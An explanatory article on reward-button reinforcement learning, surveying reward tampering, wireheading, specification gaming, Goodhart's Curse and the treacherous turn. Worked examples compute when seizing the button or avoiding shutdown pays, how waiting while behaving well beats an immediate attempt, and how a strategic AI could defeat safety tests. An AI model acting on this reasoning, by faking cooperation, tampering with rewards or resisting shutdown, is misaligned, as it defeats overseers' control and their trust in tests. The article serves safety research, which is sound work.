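# The reward button: why a system trained by human-pressed rewards may seek control of the button

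## The reward button and the terms of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from a score, called the reward. The system acts and receives a reward, and a learning procedure adjusts the system so that high rewards come more often. For a game of chess, a few lines of code can supply the reward, such as 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. For many other tasks, nobody knows how to write that code, so a person watches the system and sends the reward by hand. The device for sending it is called a reward button, and the person who decides when to press it is the presser. "Reward button" also covers rewards that depend on a person's act of approval but involve no physical button.

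The hope behind the method, according to an article in The Conversation, is that if the system gets reward only when it does what people want, the actions that bring the most reward will accomplish what people want. The researchers who wrote the article doubt that this holds for very capable systems, which might find it easier to fool the person pressing the button, or to take the button, than to do the task. Whether they are right depends a good deal on how such systems learn and what information they get from the task.

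### Agent, policy, return

In the standard terms of reinforcement learning, the agent is the system that chooses actions, and the environment is everything else. At each time step the agent receives some information about the state of the environment, takes an action, and gets a reward. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation, and learning means changing the policy.

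A simple example comes from *Environmental goals*, a page on Arbital, a wiki where the AI alignment writer Eliezer Yudkowsky set out many of his ideas. Somebody wants an agent, such as a robot arm, to put one apricot on a plate. The agent receives a video feed of the room and a reward signal, which a person sends by pressing a button when they see an apricot on the plate.

*Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, by Knox, Stone and Breazeal, describes a wheeled robot, Nexi, trained with literal reward buttons. One button on a presentation remote sent +1 and another sent −1. Nexi could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still, and it chose among these actions using only its distance and angle to an object that the trainer moved around the room. Knox did all the training and taught five different policies by changing only what he rewarded. One policy was to drive up to the object and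 stop just short of it, which took 27 minutes of active training. In another, called "toy tantrum", the robot swung from side to side until the object was back in front of it.

*Deep TAMER* (2017) reports an experiment in which nine people used live feedback to train agents on a bowling game. After 15 minutes, all nine agents scored at least as well as their trainers had. People can therefore reward a performance they could not give themselves, which is much of the method's attraction.

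In the formal theory the agent's aim is to collect as much reward as it can over time. The sum of the rewards over one run is the return. Chance may enter through the environment or through the policy itself, so the theory compares policies by their expected return, the average over all the runs that might happen. For a policy $\pi$ and a run of $m$ steps, with $R_t$ the reward at step $t$, this is

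$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R_1+R_2+\dots+R_m\right].$$

An optimal policy is one that makes $J$ as large as possible.

The horizon is how far ahead the agent counts reward when it chooses. Here it is a hard stop: $m$ steps and nothing afterwards. For runs with no natural end the usual device is a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, which shrinks a reward the longer it takes to arrive:

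$$J_\gamma(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R_1+\gamma R_2+\gamma^2 R_3+\dots\right].$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. This is 10 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma=0.99$, so these discount factors loosely correspond to horizons of 10 and 100 steps.

The choice of horizon can change the best policy. Suppose the person presses once for every apricot that arrives. The robot can hand over the one apricot within reach for one press now, or it can spend three steps fetching a crate and then earn a press on each of the next four. With $\gamma=0.5$, the crate is worth about 0.23 and the single apricot is worth 1, so the robot should ignore the crate. With $\gamma=0.9$, the crate is worth about 2.5, so the robot should fetch it.

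Nexi's discount factor was 0. It learned to predict the reward its trainer would give for each action in each position, and it took the action with the highest prediction, regardless of what came later. Knox and colleagues chose this because a trainer who approves of an action has already thought about where it leads, so the button press already reflects a judgement about the future and the robot need not make its own. However, the trainer has to teach the right action in every situation. An agent with a longer horizon needs reward only for good outcomes and can find the actions itself. Most of the arguments about the reward button concern agents that can do this.

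### Repeating what worked, and predicting what will

One of the two broad ways to learn from reward is model-free, in which the learner has no representation of how the world works. Some model-free learners become more likely to repeat whatever they did before a reward. Others store an estimate of the return that has tended to follow each action in each situation, and pick the action with the highest estimate. Edward Thorndike's "law of effect", from his work on animals in the early twentieth century, is much the same idea, in which a response followed by satisfaction becomes more likely the next time.

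A model-based learner learns what each action leads to and how much reward each outcome brings. It can then use this model to predict the returns of different sequences of actions and choose the sequence with the highest. This is called planning, and it lets the learner combine facts it has never encountered together.

An experiment with rats shows the difference. In 1981 the psychologists Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then they took the lever away, gave the rats free pellets, and injected some of them with a drug that causes nausea, until those rats stopped eating the pellets. Finally they put the lever back, disconnected from the dispenser. The injected rats pressed less than the others from the start, although no rat had ever pressed a lever and then felt sick. The usual explanation, which not every psychologist accepts, is that the rats combined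 "the lever brings pellets" with "pellets make me ill", as a model-based learner would. Adams then repeated the test with rats that had made 500 rewarded presses instead of 100. These rats pressed as much as ever, apparently because the extra practice had turned pressing from a planned action into a habit.

Whether a system is model-free or model-based affects how it could learn to take control of the reward button. A model-free learner has to hit the button by chance and receive reward before it starts to repeat the movement, so it won't learn to do this if its arm never reaches the button during training. A model-based learner with a good enough model could predict that touching the button brings reward without ever having touched it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, see no obstacle to this in principle, because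 people can easily work out how this kind of shortcut brings reward, and a future system built to maximise reward could too. Their argument leaves open how good the model would have to be.

The terms "model-free" and "model-based" describe training procedures. A large neural network trained with a model-free procedure may still have learned to predict and plan, because prediction helped it earn reward. Knowing the algorithm is therefore not enough to predict how the trained system would behave near a reward button.

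### From the apricot to the number

Suppose an apricot lies on the plate. Light from it reaches the person's eye, or a camera whose picture the person is watching. The person judges that it is an apricot and that it is on the plate, and presses the button. The press closes a circuit, which sends a signal along a wire to a computer, and the computer records a number, say 1. The learning procedure uses that number to change the system's parameters so that the actions of the last few moments become more likely.

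The designers care about the apricot, but the system receives a number as its reward. It also has a video feed, but nothing in the feed marks an apricot as better than an empty plate until a number has done so. The observer, the button, the wire and the input channel are all meant to make the number agree with the apricot, and Arbital lists four ways in which a capable agent might break that agreement. It could corrupt the observer's judgement with easily made fake apricots, gain control of the physical button, change what a press does to the signal, or take over the channel on which the number arrives. Researchers have several overlapping names for such interference, including wireheading and reward tampering. Arbital treats all four as one problem because training shapes the agent around something it senses rather than around the apricot itself.

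Links also fail when nobody is interfering. Infrared cameras tracked the object that Nexi was supposed to approach or avoid, and when the trainer carried it out of their range, the robot's estimate of its position froze. The trainer could still see the object and kept pressing. Each press then counted for or against an action as if the object were still at its last tracked position. Knox and colleagues report that the most common cause of failed sessions was the trainer not noticing this, which they fixed with an audible alarm.

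The chess program has little or no comparable problem, because its moves cannot alter the code that scores its games. Textbook theory likewise treats the computation of reward as part of the environment and assumes that the agent cannot rewrite it at will. But a button on a table is in the same room as the plate, and an arm that can move apricots can probably reach it. Everitt and colleagues point out that tampering becomes possible when the agent acts in the same environment that computes its rewards.

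They also supply names for the two ends of the chain. The observed reward is the reward the agent actually receives. The intended reward is the one that would encourage the task the designers have in mind, so here it is 1 when an apricot lies on the plate and 0 when none does. What produces the observed reward is the reward process, which includes sensors, some function that turns their data into a number, and sometimes a way for the user to correct that function. In the apricot case the person's eyes and judgement are part of it. The two rewards can agree or disagree in four ways:

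| | Observed reward 1 | Observed reward 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended reward 1** (apricot on the plate) | The person sees the apricot and presses | The person has looked away, or the wire is loose |
| **Intended reward 0** (no apricot on the plate) | The person presses for a wax apricot, or the arm leans on the button | The person sees an empty plate and waits |

$R_t$ is the observed reward and $R^{*}_t$ is the intended one. Training pushes up the expected sum of $R_t$, but the designers want a high expected sum of $R^{*}_t$. If the two rewards agree in every state the agent could bring about, any policy that maximizes one expected sum also maximizes the other. A more capable agent can bring about more states, so the rewards must agree in more of them.

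Nobody receives the intended reward $R^{*}_t$, and usually nobody can compute it. If the designers could reliably calculate it for every state, they would send that number to the system and do without the presser.

### Thumbs, raters and graders

Today's language models learn partly from modern versions of the reward button. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training loop behind ChatGPT. The company gives the model a prompt, the model writes responses, the company rates them using a set of reward signals, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. In reinforcement learning terms, the response is the action, the model is the policy, and the update is model-free. The model doesn't need to read its own rating in this loop, whereas Arbital's agent senses its reward directly.

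An April 2025 update to ChatGPT used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from users as one of its signals. This is the closest match to the button on the table, since a user reads an answer, judges it and clicks. But the first link is now something like "an answer that is true and useful", which is much vaguer than an apricot. A user who asked because they did not know will have trouble telling whether the answer meets that description.

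Developers also pay people to compare answers. In the usual arrangement, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, a rater sees a question $x$ and two candidate answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and chooses one. This choice is the press, but it carries no number, so developers have to infer one. They assume that every answer has a score $r(x,y)$ and that the gap between two scores fixes the odds of the choice:

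$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\right)}}.$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, a rater is equally likely to choose either of two options with equal scores. An option that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead raises this to 88%. A reward model is a program that has learned the scores $r$ from many such choices, and training a system on its output is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes the change as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned preference models.

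During training, a reward model scores each new answer, and the score is used to update the system without anyone reading the answer. People pressed the button earlier, for other answers, although some developers keep collecting new comparisons during training. The observed reward is therefore the model's estimate of what a rater would have chosen, and it includes the rater's mistakes as well as the model's own. The system also has less influence over the person pressing the button, since an answer written today cannot affect a choice made last month. Everitt and colleagues analyse agents that learn while acting in the world that rewards them. They expect many of their results to apply in some form to training on stored data, but they leave the details to later work.

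An automated grader is even further from the reward button. OpenAI lists the correctness of answers among its signals, and in mathematics or programming a program can often check this by comparing the answer with a stored solution or running the code against a set of tests. The grader checks each answer and issues the reward without a person's approval, though someone approved the tests in advance. Whether it still counts as a reward button is a matter of degree. Observed and intended reward can still differ, because code can pass the tests and still not work.

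## How the best way to earn presses changes with capability

A robot arm that can barely lift an apricot has one good way to earn presses: putting apricots on the plate. An arm that can also mould wax, reach the button or talk to the presser has several, and the one that earns the most presses may have nothing to do with apricots. The rule for giving reward is the same in both cases, but the more capable arm can think of and carry out more policies.

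### Perverse optima

Write $\Pi$ for that set and, as before, $J(\pi)$ for the observed reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect to collect. Let $V(\pi)$ be the value of the result by the designers' own standard, with 0 set at the result they would have had if they had never switched the system on. A policy $\pi$ in $\Pi$ is a perverse optimum if

$$J(\pi)\ge J(\pi')\ \text{ for every } \pi'\in\Pi,\qquad\text{and}\qquad V(\pi)<0.$$

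A robot that knocks plates off the table does harm, but if this also loses it presses, it is just performing badly and more training should help. More training can't help with a perverse optimum, because no available policy earns more presses. $V$ is also broader than the intended reward. The intended reward for the apricot task never falls below 0, but the designers would surely consider having the presser locked in a cupboard worse than having no robot.

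Whether a perverse optimum exists depends on $\Pi$. Yudkowsky makes this dependence precise in Arbital's *Context disaster*, a page about systems that behave well while weak and badly once they are stronger. Call the criterion that the AI maximizes $U$. At time $t$ the AI chooses from a narrow set $\Pi_1$ and settles on $\pi_1$, the policy it expects to score highest on $U$. By a later time $u$ it has become more capable, and it picks $\pi_2$ from a wider set $\Pi_2$ by the same criterion. His condition for "more options, more problems" has three parts:

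$$\mathbb E_{\mathbb Q,t}[V\mid\pi_1]>0,\qquad \mathbb E_{\mathbb P,t}[V\mid\pi_1]>0,\qquad \mathbb E_{\mathbb P,u}[V\mid\pi_2]<0.$$

Here $\mathbb Q$ stands for the programmers' beliefs and $\mathbb P$ for the AI's. At first, both expect the AI's policy to turn out well by the programmers' values. Later the AI expects its new best policy to turn out badly by those values but follows it anyway, because $U$ never contained them. Yudkowsky offers this only as a semi-formalization, which does not include an estimate of how likely the failure is.

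Yudkowsky's example is an AI that maximizes smiles. While it is weak, it can only make people smile by doing its work well. Later it could give them heroin, stretch their mouths with steel fingers, or fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces, and the last of these produces by far the most "smiles". He does not apply the condition to a reward button on that page, but it is easy to do so. Let $U$ be the expected number of presses. $\Pi_1$ contains ways of moving apricots, and $\Pi_2$ adds using wax apricots, threatening the presser and resting an arm on the button. The condition holds if one of these additions earns more presses than honest work and leaves the designers worse off than if they had no robot.

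Arbital also has an untested toy problem in which the best way to earn reward changes with capability. During training, the designers clip the agent's outputs to a small range, such as 0 to 0.5, so that it can only affect parts of the environment where reward arrives exactly when there is an apricot on the plate. When they remove the clip, the agent can also affect other parts, some of which give reward more easily and without any apricot. Yudkowsky expects an agent trained by current methods to make apricots in the first phase and then learn the easier route. His criterion for a good method is that the agent uses its wider range to get better at making apricots, which rules out simply switching off learning after the first phase.

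### Goodhart's Curse

Yudkowsky expects a wider set of options to lead to worse results, though it might just as well contain better ways of delivering apricots. His reason is what he calls Goodhart's Curse, which Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* builds from two older ideas.

One is the optimizer's curse. Someone who chooses from many options by picking the one with the highest estimated value will tend to pick one they have overestimated, even if their estimates are right on average. Yudkowsky imagines five actions that are really worth \$10 each, with estimates that are typically off by \$2, and five that are worth −\$20 each, with estimates that are typically off by \$100. The highest estimate then belongs to one of the bad actions about nine times in ten. Adding more options increases the average error in the highest estimate.

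The other idea is Goodhart's Law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. IBM once paid programmers by the line of code, which gave them a reason to write more lines whether or not the program needed them. Together, the two ideas suggest that a system that searches hard for high $U$ will tend to find places where $U$ is higher than $V$ warrants, even if the system has no wish to cheat anyone.

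With a reward button, those places are the policies that earn undeserved presses. An undeserved press adds as much to the count as a deserved one, so a search for the highest count doesn't distinguish between them. This differs from the optimizer's curse, where the person who picks a −\$20 action has misjudged its value. A planner that expects many presses from holding down the button may be predicting the presses correctly, so better estimates would not prevent this.

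It is unclear how general the curse is. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody has yet convincingly written out its exact conditions, and he credits the researcher Scott Garrabrant with a case that limits it. If two quantities are positively correlated and jointly normal, choosing the highest value of one is the best way to get a high value of the other. An imperfect measure is therefore not enough by itself to cause trouble.

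Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, comes closer to stating a condition. He studies a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) in which true value depends on several features of the world, a proxy tracks only some of them, and every feature uses up limited resources. Maximizing the proxy drives every untracked feature to its minimum, because any resources spent on those features could have gone to the proxy.

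Whether this leaves people worse off depends on where they started. In Neth's example, value is the sum of happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, the resource limit is $2^x+2^y\le 20$, and the proxy counts only happiness. Maximizing the proxy leads to $x\approx4.25$ and $y=0$, for a total value of about 4.25. That is a loss if the world started at $x=y=3$, with a total of 6, but a small gain if it started at $x=y=2$, with a total of 4.

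Neth's condition for harm, Actual Balance, holds when some untracked feature is above its minimum today and any achievable world with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. For a reward button, an obvious candidate is the presser's freedom to withhold a press. It reduces the number of presses the system gets, and most people would rather have no robot than lose that freedom. Neth's results concern the long run and mostly leave out uncertainty and strategic behaviour, so they don't show how capable a system must be before the harm begins.

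### When an attempt pays

Some invented numbers show how the best policy can switch. Suppose that honest work earns a press on 90% of days, that at the end of each day there is a 1% chance that people end the project, and that the system's horizon is 1,000 days. Honest work is then worth

$$0.9\left(1+0.99+0.99^2+\dots+0.99^{999}\right)\approx 90\ \text{presses}.$$

The system could try to take the button instead. If it succeeds, it gets a press every day for 1,000 days and nobody can end the project, but if it fails, people switch it off and it gets nothing. If the probability of success is $p$, the attempt earns $1000p$ presses on average, so it is the better choice once $p$ exceeds about 0.09.

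This low threshold depends heavily on the other numbers:

| Daily chance that people end the project | Horizon | Presses from honest work | Presses from a successful attempt | An attempt pays if $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 days | 90 | 1,000 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 100 days | 57 | 100 | 0.57 |
| 1% | 10 days | 8.6 | 10 | 0.86 |
| None | 1,000 days | 900 | 1,000 | 0.90 |

If there is no risk of the project ending early, a system that tries to take the button gives up 900 presses for a chance at 1,000, which is a poor gamble unless success is nearly certain. A 10-day horizon has almost the same effect, which is why short horizons look attractive as a remedy. Taking the button must also remove the risk of shutdown. If people could still end the project with a 1% chance each day, success would yield only about 100 presses instead of 1,000, and the chance of success needed to justify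 the attempt would go back up to 0.9. So in this example the system gains much more from avoiding shutdown than from collecting the presses that honest work misses.

Capability affects the best policy mainly through $p$. For the weak arm, $p$ is close to 0 and honest work is clearly best. As the system improves, $p$ may rise past 0.09, and the best policy then changes even though the reward and the presser stay the same. The system presumably gets better at honest work too, but this has little effect. Even perfect work, earning a press every day of the project (about 100 in all), would raise the threshold only from 0.09 to 0.10.

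All of this assumes a planner that cares only about the number of presses and estimates its own chances fairly accurately. A trained system may not care about presses at all. If it cared about apricots, for example, it would see little value in 1,000 presses that brought it none.

People can also make failure worse for the agent. Stuart Armstrong's *A toy model of the treacherous turn* describes a small game in which an agent earns hearts from a machine run by a shopkeeper, who wants crystals in return. Without precautions, the agent can walk over to the machine and use it. Armstrong then adds a wall of ice around the shopkeeper and the machine, and a kill button that resets the agent and takes away many of its hearts. The agent still needs a bow to break ice elsewhere on the map and get some of the crystals, and the same bow can break the wall and kill the shopkeeper. Armstrong observes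 that each precaution makes misbehaviour harder and its consequences worse, since the only effective way to get the most hearts now begins with killing the shopkeeper.

In the example with the presses, a penalty of 1,000 presses for a failed attempt would raise the threshold from 0.09 to about 0.55. The system would make fewer attempts, and the ones it did make would be more likely to work.

### Waiting for a better chance

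So far the system has had to choose once, between working and attempting. It could also do one and then the other. Suppose $p$ is 0.15 today and the system expects it to reach 0.5 after 100 days, perhaps because people keep giving it better tools. An attempt today is worth 150 presses, which already beats honest work. But 100 days of honest work bring about 57 presses on average, with a 37% chance that the project is still running at the end of them. An attempt at that point has an even chance of 900 presses. The whole plan is worth

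$$57+0.37\times0.5\times900\approx 222\ \text{presses},$$

with the 37% rounded from $0.99^{100}$. Waiting is expensive, since people will probably have ended the project before day 100, and it is still the best of the three plans. Until day 100 the system earns a press on 90% of days, exactly as a system would that never meant to touch the button.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this pattern the treacherous turn in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The AI cooperates while it is weak, then pursues its own goals once it is strong enough that nobody can stop it. LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn* gives two reasons why the change would come at a threshold. A weak agent gets more by cooperating than it could take by force, and it has to avoid giving its operators a reason to shut it down or change its goals. Neither reason applies to an agent that is strong enough.

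In Arbital's notation, only the middle condition changes:

$$\mathbb E_{\mathbb P,t}[V\mid\pi_1]<0.$$

The programmers still expect the early policy to turn out well, but the AI knows that it won't. In the example, $\pi_1$ is the whole plan of working for 100 days and then attempting to take control of the button. Yudkowsky also gives a more precise version, in which the AI expects good results up to time $u$ and bad ones over the long run.

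Correcting a system may even teach it to wait. Yudkowsky imagines a smile-maximizing AI that discovers tickling, so its programmers change its goals to exclude tickling. Later it works out that heroin would produce more of what it is maximizing. It remembers that the programmers changed its goals last time, so for now it avoids using heroin and behaves as reassuringly as it can.

The plan requires a system to know a lot. Armstrong's agent must be able to overpower the shopkeeper, know that it can, and want to. It must also know that the shopkeeper is unaware of all this. Armstrong thinks selection could produce such an agent even if it started with no motive to deceive. If mild rudeness helps agents collect crystals, but the shopkeeper shuts down any agent that looks rude, the agents that do best will be rude in ways the shopkeeper can't detect. The mechanisms that hide small faults could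 later hide large ones. The argument is a chain of seven assumptions, and Armstrong assigns no probabilities to them.

*A gym gridworld environment for the treacherous turn* turns Armstrong's game into a program with a real learning agent. Each run lasts 200 steps. For the first 100, the agent's bow kills the shopkeeper with probability 0.5, and after that it always kills him. The agent receives +1 for a heart, −10 for a shot that the shopkeeper survives, and −100 for trying the heart machine while he is alive. After 2,000 runs, the agent had learned to deliver crystals during the first half of a run and to kill the shopkeeper and use the machine during the second.

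This is a small version of the waiting plan, but the agent found it by trial and error, over many runs in which it could attack and see what happened. Commenters objected that in a real treacherous turn, the system must predict what it would gain by misbehaving before it has ever done so. The programmer agreed that the agent had not modelled its supervisor or hidden anything, since it was responding to a visible change of weapon.

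The objection matters because a system that has to learn by failing will fail where people can see it. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel expects this early exposure, sometimes called the "sordid stumble". In a 2016 argument quoted on LessWrong, he said that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, because a web of lies soon becomes complicated. The reply on the same page is that a great many tasks reward general capability and few reward having exactly human goals, so a system may develop the skill to deceive before it acquires human values.

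With these invented numbers, a planner that did not foresee its chances improving would try to take control of the button as soon as $p$ passed 0.09, and it would fail about nine times in ten. Whether people get the warning of a failed attempt depends on whether the system can forecast its own progress before an attempt becomes worthwhile.

### The safety-test objection

An obvious response is to test the system before trusting it. John Danaher, a legal scholar who writes on the philosophy of technology, set out this response on behalf of critics of Bostrom. It has two premises and a conclusion:

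1. People can keep an AI in a constrained environment and test it rigorously before release.
2. An AI that behaves well throughout such tests is very probably safe.
3. So careful testing can prevent a catastrophe.

Yudkowsky's reply on Arbital challenges both premises. Against the first, he points out that the fastest project may not be a careful one. There may also be no system anyone can build that passes a strict test, in which case somebody eventually lowers the standard. And the constrained environment may leak, because the AI can affect the world through the people observing it. This problem is hard to avoid with a reward button, since the person pressing it is part of the set-up.

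He mainly disputes the second premise. Draws from one barrel give statistical guarantees about later draws from the same barrel, but a weak AI and a strong one are different barrels. Tests on the weak AI can still be useful, because similar barrels can have similar contents. But inferring the strong AI's behavior from the weak one's requires a separate argument, and a strategic AI undermines the usual one. Yudkowsky imagines a man who is due to hand over a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that would let a con man steal ten billion instead. Asking him for five-dollar bills on Tuesday wouldn't show whether he is honest, since an altruist and a con man would both hand them over.

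Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first. In the waiting plan, a system that is waiting to take the button is exactly as likely to behave well for 100 days as an honest worker. An observer who thought the two equally probable on day 1 should therefore still think so on day 100.

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher worries about where this kind of reasoning leads. The paper compares Bostrom with religious believers who hold that apparently pointless suffering may serve some good that humans cannot grasp. Both appeal to a mind far beyond ours to argue that we can't infer how things are from how they seem. Danaher writes that if an AI can hide its abilities as well as its aims, then for all anyone knows, Google's self-driving car is already biding its time.

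He sees two possible responses. One is to treat the conclusion as absurd, a narrow version of David Hume's doubt that past sunrises give us any reason to expect another, and go back to trusting careful tests. The other is to accept it, which he thinks would mean shutting down AI research altogether. He doesn't choose between them, and asks for clearer standards for deciding which mere possibilities deserve weight.

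Yudkowsky answers that his doubt is much narrower than this. A con man has an obvious reason to practise a warm handshake, while the supposed route from malaria to some greater good is strained. Yudkowsky also rejects only evidence from the short-term results of outward behaviour. People could still learn something by monitoring and permanently recording the AI's thought processes, to catch its first intention to hide them. In passages that Danaher quotes, Bostrom is more pessimistic about such monitoring, because a clever enough AI might suspect it and adjust its thinking. Danaher's charge therefore applies more to Bostrom than to Yudkowsky.

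Yudkowsky seems right on the narrow point, but the argument only applies to a system that can already model its testers and plan around them. There was little reason to think a 2015 self-driving car could do either.

### What tests of a weak system can still show

Tests can catch impatient systems. Suppose that before testing you think a system has an 80% chance of being honest, a 10% chance of grabbing the button at the first opportunity, and a 10% chance of waiting. You give it several easy opportunities and it takes none of them. This rules out the second possibility, so the chance that the system is honest rises to about 89%. The chance that it is waiting also rises, to about 11%, and repeating the same tests will not lower that chance.

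Testers can do better if the system cannot tell a test from a real opportunity. In the earlier example, suppose nine out of ten apparent chances to take the button are staged, and an attempt on a real one would succeed half the time. An attempt then has a 0.05 probability of success, below the threshold of 0.09, so even a planner that values only presses would get more of them on average by continuing to work.

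*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) models this kind of testing as a game in which simulated decisions look to the agent exactly like real ones. It finds that the tests screen out misaligned agents, because the chance that an agent with a fixed probability of misbehaving escapes notice falls exponentially with the number of tests. An agent with a 10% chance of misbehaving per test would get through 50 tests about once in 200 tries. The tests also give the remaining agents a reason to behave well most or all of the time. *Friend or Foe* (2025) describes a similar result by Chen and colleagues (2024), in which a designer with enough tests, facing an AI with imperfect recall, gets the best outcome available.

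Both results require the AI to be unable to tell whether it is being tested. According to *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025), when an evaluator tests one copy of an AI and deploys another, the deployed copy must be unable to recall that the testing is over. This is plausible for a short written task. It is harder to arrange when the test offers a chance to take real control of a reward process, because the testers would have to fake the power as well as the opportunity, and a more capable system has more ways to check. A system that behaves well only because it might be in a test also has no reason to continue once it is sure that it isn't.

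The agent in the example plans over long periods. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that tests of sufficiently capable agents of this kind are unlikely to uncover a tendency to deceive people and resist their control. They therefore propose that governments forbid developers to build such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. The case for a ban is weaker if evidence from inside the system, such as the record of its thinking that Yudkowsky suggests, can make up for what the tests miss.

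## Wireheading, reward tampering and specification gaming told apart

A robot can get the button pressed without delivering a real apricot by serving a wax one, threatening the person who presses the button, or resting its own arm on it. These methods act at different points between the plate and the reward number, so a precaution against one may not prevent another. A lock on the button, for example, won't stop the robot from making wax fruit.

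### Where the agent interferes

The reward function is the part of the reward process that produces the number. With a reward button, it is mostly the presser's judgement. Everitt and colleagues divide reward tampering into improper influence on the reward function and improper influence on the information that reaches it.

Reward function tampering includes rewriting the function's code, overwriting its output, and corrupting the feedback that people use to train or update it. Some researchers call the last of these feedback tampering. In one hypothetical example, an agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to write its own update, which replaces the reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward.

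Input tampering gives the reward function false information without changing the function itself. A self-driving car might discover a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and then stop driving. The reward function still rewards arrival, as its designers wrote it, but it receives the wrong position. In the extreme case, an agent builds a "delusion box" around itself and its reward function and controls everything that reaches them.

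Specification gaming needs neither kind of interference. Suppose the code gives a reward whenever something round and orange is on the plate, and the robot puts an orange there. The camera shows the orange accurately and the code applies its rule correctly, but the rule itself is faulty.

Everitt and colleagues leave gaming out because it needs a different fix. They look for designs that give an agent no reason to interfere with its reward process, but a robot built that way could still collect rewards for oranges. A perfect rule, meanwhile, would not protect against an agent that can overwrite the number. The two categories overlap somewhat, since they also describe input tampering as a kind of gaming, in which the agent exploits the reward function by giving it false information. Input tampering still differs from the orange case because the agent changes how the information relates to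 the facts, while the robot changes only what is on the plate.

### The rats and the word "wireheading"

Wireheading is the older word for much of this, and AI researchers usually explain it by a famous experiment on rats. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999), a memoir of the psychologist who made the discovery, describes how the work began at McGill University in Montreal. Olds put an electrode into a rat's brain and pressed a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. The rat kept going back to the place where it had last received one. By giving a burst for each step in the right direction, Olds could steer it to almost any spot in the box.

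He then kept the rat without food for 24 hours and put it on a T-shaped platform with food at the end of each arm. The rat received the current halfway along the right arm. It learned to go there, and it always stopped there without going on to the food.

Until then a person had decided when to press. Olds and Milner then gave the rat a lever that switched on the current, and reported the results in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954). According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, a summary of the paper, each rat's lever worked for three hours and did nothing for another half-hour. The experimenters counted the 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed at least once. If the rat pressed more while the lever worked, they took the current to be rewarding. In the septal area, near the middle of the brain, the current's control over behaviour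 was "extreme". At some other sites it had no effect, and at others the rats did all they could to avoid it.

Everitt and colleagues write that the rats forgot to eat and sleep. But in Olds's own account, which Thompson quotes, the first rat at the lever pressed about once every five seconds, and when the experimenter turned off the current, it pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. The claim about food has better support. *Dopamine and Beyond*, a review of later work, reports that rats will pursue the current over food and water. It is less clear that they enjoy it. Researchers first assumed they did, but *Seeking motivation and reward* points out that the current also makes animals sniff and explore more, which suggests that it may drive them to seek things instead.

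Experimenters gave the rats access to the reward signal by implanting the electrode, wiring it to a lever and putting the animal next to the lever. The experiment shows how strongly an animal may pursue such a signal when it is not tied to food or anything else the animal needs. It does not test whether an animal would go looking for the wire.

The word "wireheading" comes from science fiction. Larry Niven coined it in a 1969 novella about a man who apparently starved to death while a device stimulated the pleasure centre of his brain. AI researchers then borrowed the word and used it for several different things.

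*Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a short online post, uses "wireheading" most narrowly, only for tampering with the reward signal on its way into the learning algorithm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) applies the word to any tampering with the way a reward is implemented, such as a board-game program altering the sensor that counts its score. It adds that the problem is especially worrying when a human is part of the implementation, because the agent then has a reason to coerce or harm them. *AIXIjs* (2017) includes taking control of the sensors in the term, and *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* uses it for any intervention by an agent in how its own reward is provided.

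"Reward hacking" is used just as inconsistently. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as one kind of reward hacking. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* treats reward hacking as another name for specification gaming, a definition that would exclude wireheading.

### Six targets

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, try to bring some order to this. They define wireheading as corrupting the agent's internal structure to get the most reward without achieving the designers' goal, and they list six things the agent could corrupt:

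- the reward signal
- the reward function
- the observations that come from its sensors
- the process that turns the state of the world into those observations
- its beliefs about the world
- the rule by which it updates those beliefs

Which of these is worth corrupting depends on how the agent's reward is computed. A cleaning robot that loses reward for every piece of dirt it sees can gain by closing its eyes. If it instead loses reward for every piece of dirt it believes is there, closing its eyes doesn't help, because it still believes the dirt is there. But it could gain by editing the memory that stores the belief.

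Majha and colleagues also simulated agents in a small grid with a tile that corrupted one of the first four targets. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently went to that tile. It gave them far more reward than anything else on the grid, so the result mainly confirms that the simulated planners worked.

The three schemes sort the same acts as follows:

| What the agent does | Everitt and colleagues | *Clarifying wireheading terminology* | Majha and colleagues |
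|---|---|---|---|
| Puts an orange on the plate when the code rewards anything round and orange | Gaming, not tampering | Specification gaming | Specification gaming |
| Tapes a picture of an apricot over the lens | Input tampering | Input tampering | Wireheading |
| Rewrites the code so that an empty plate earns reward | Reward function tampering | Reward function tampering | Wireheading |
| Overwrites the number on its way to the learning algorithm | Reward function tampering | Wireheading | Wireheading |

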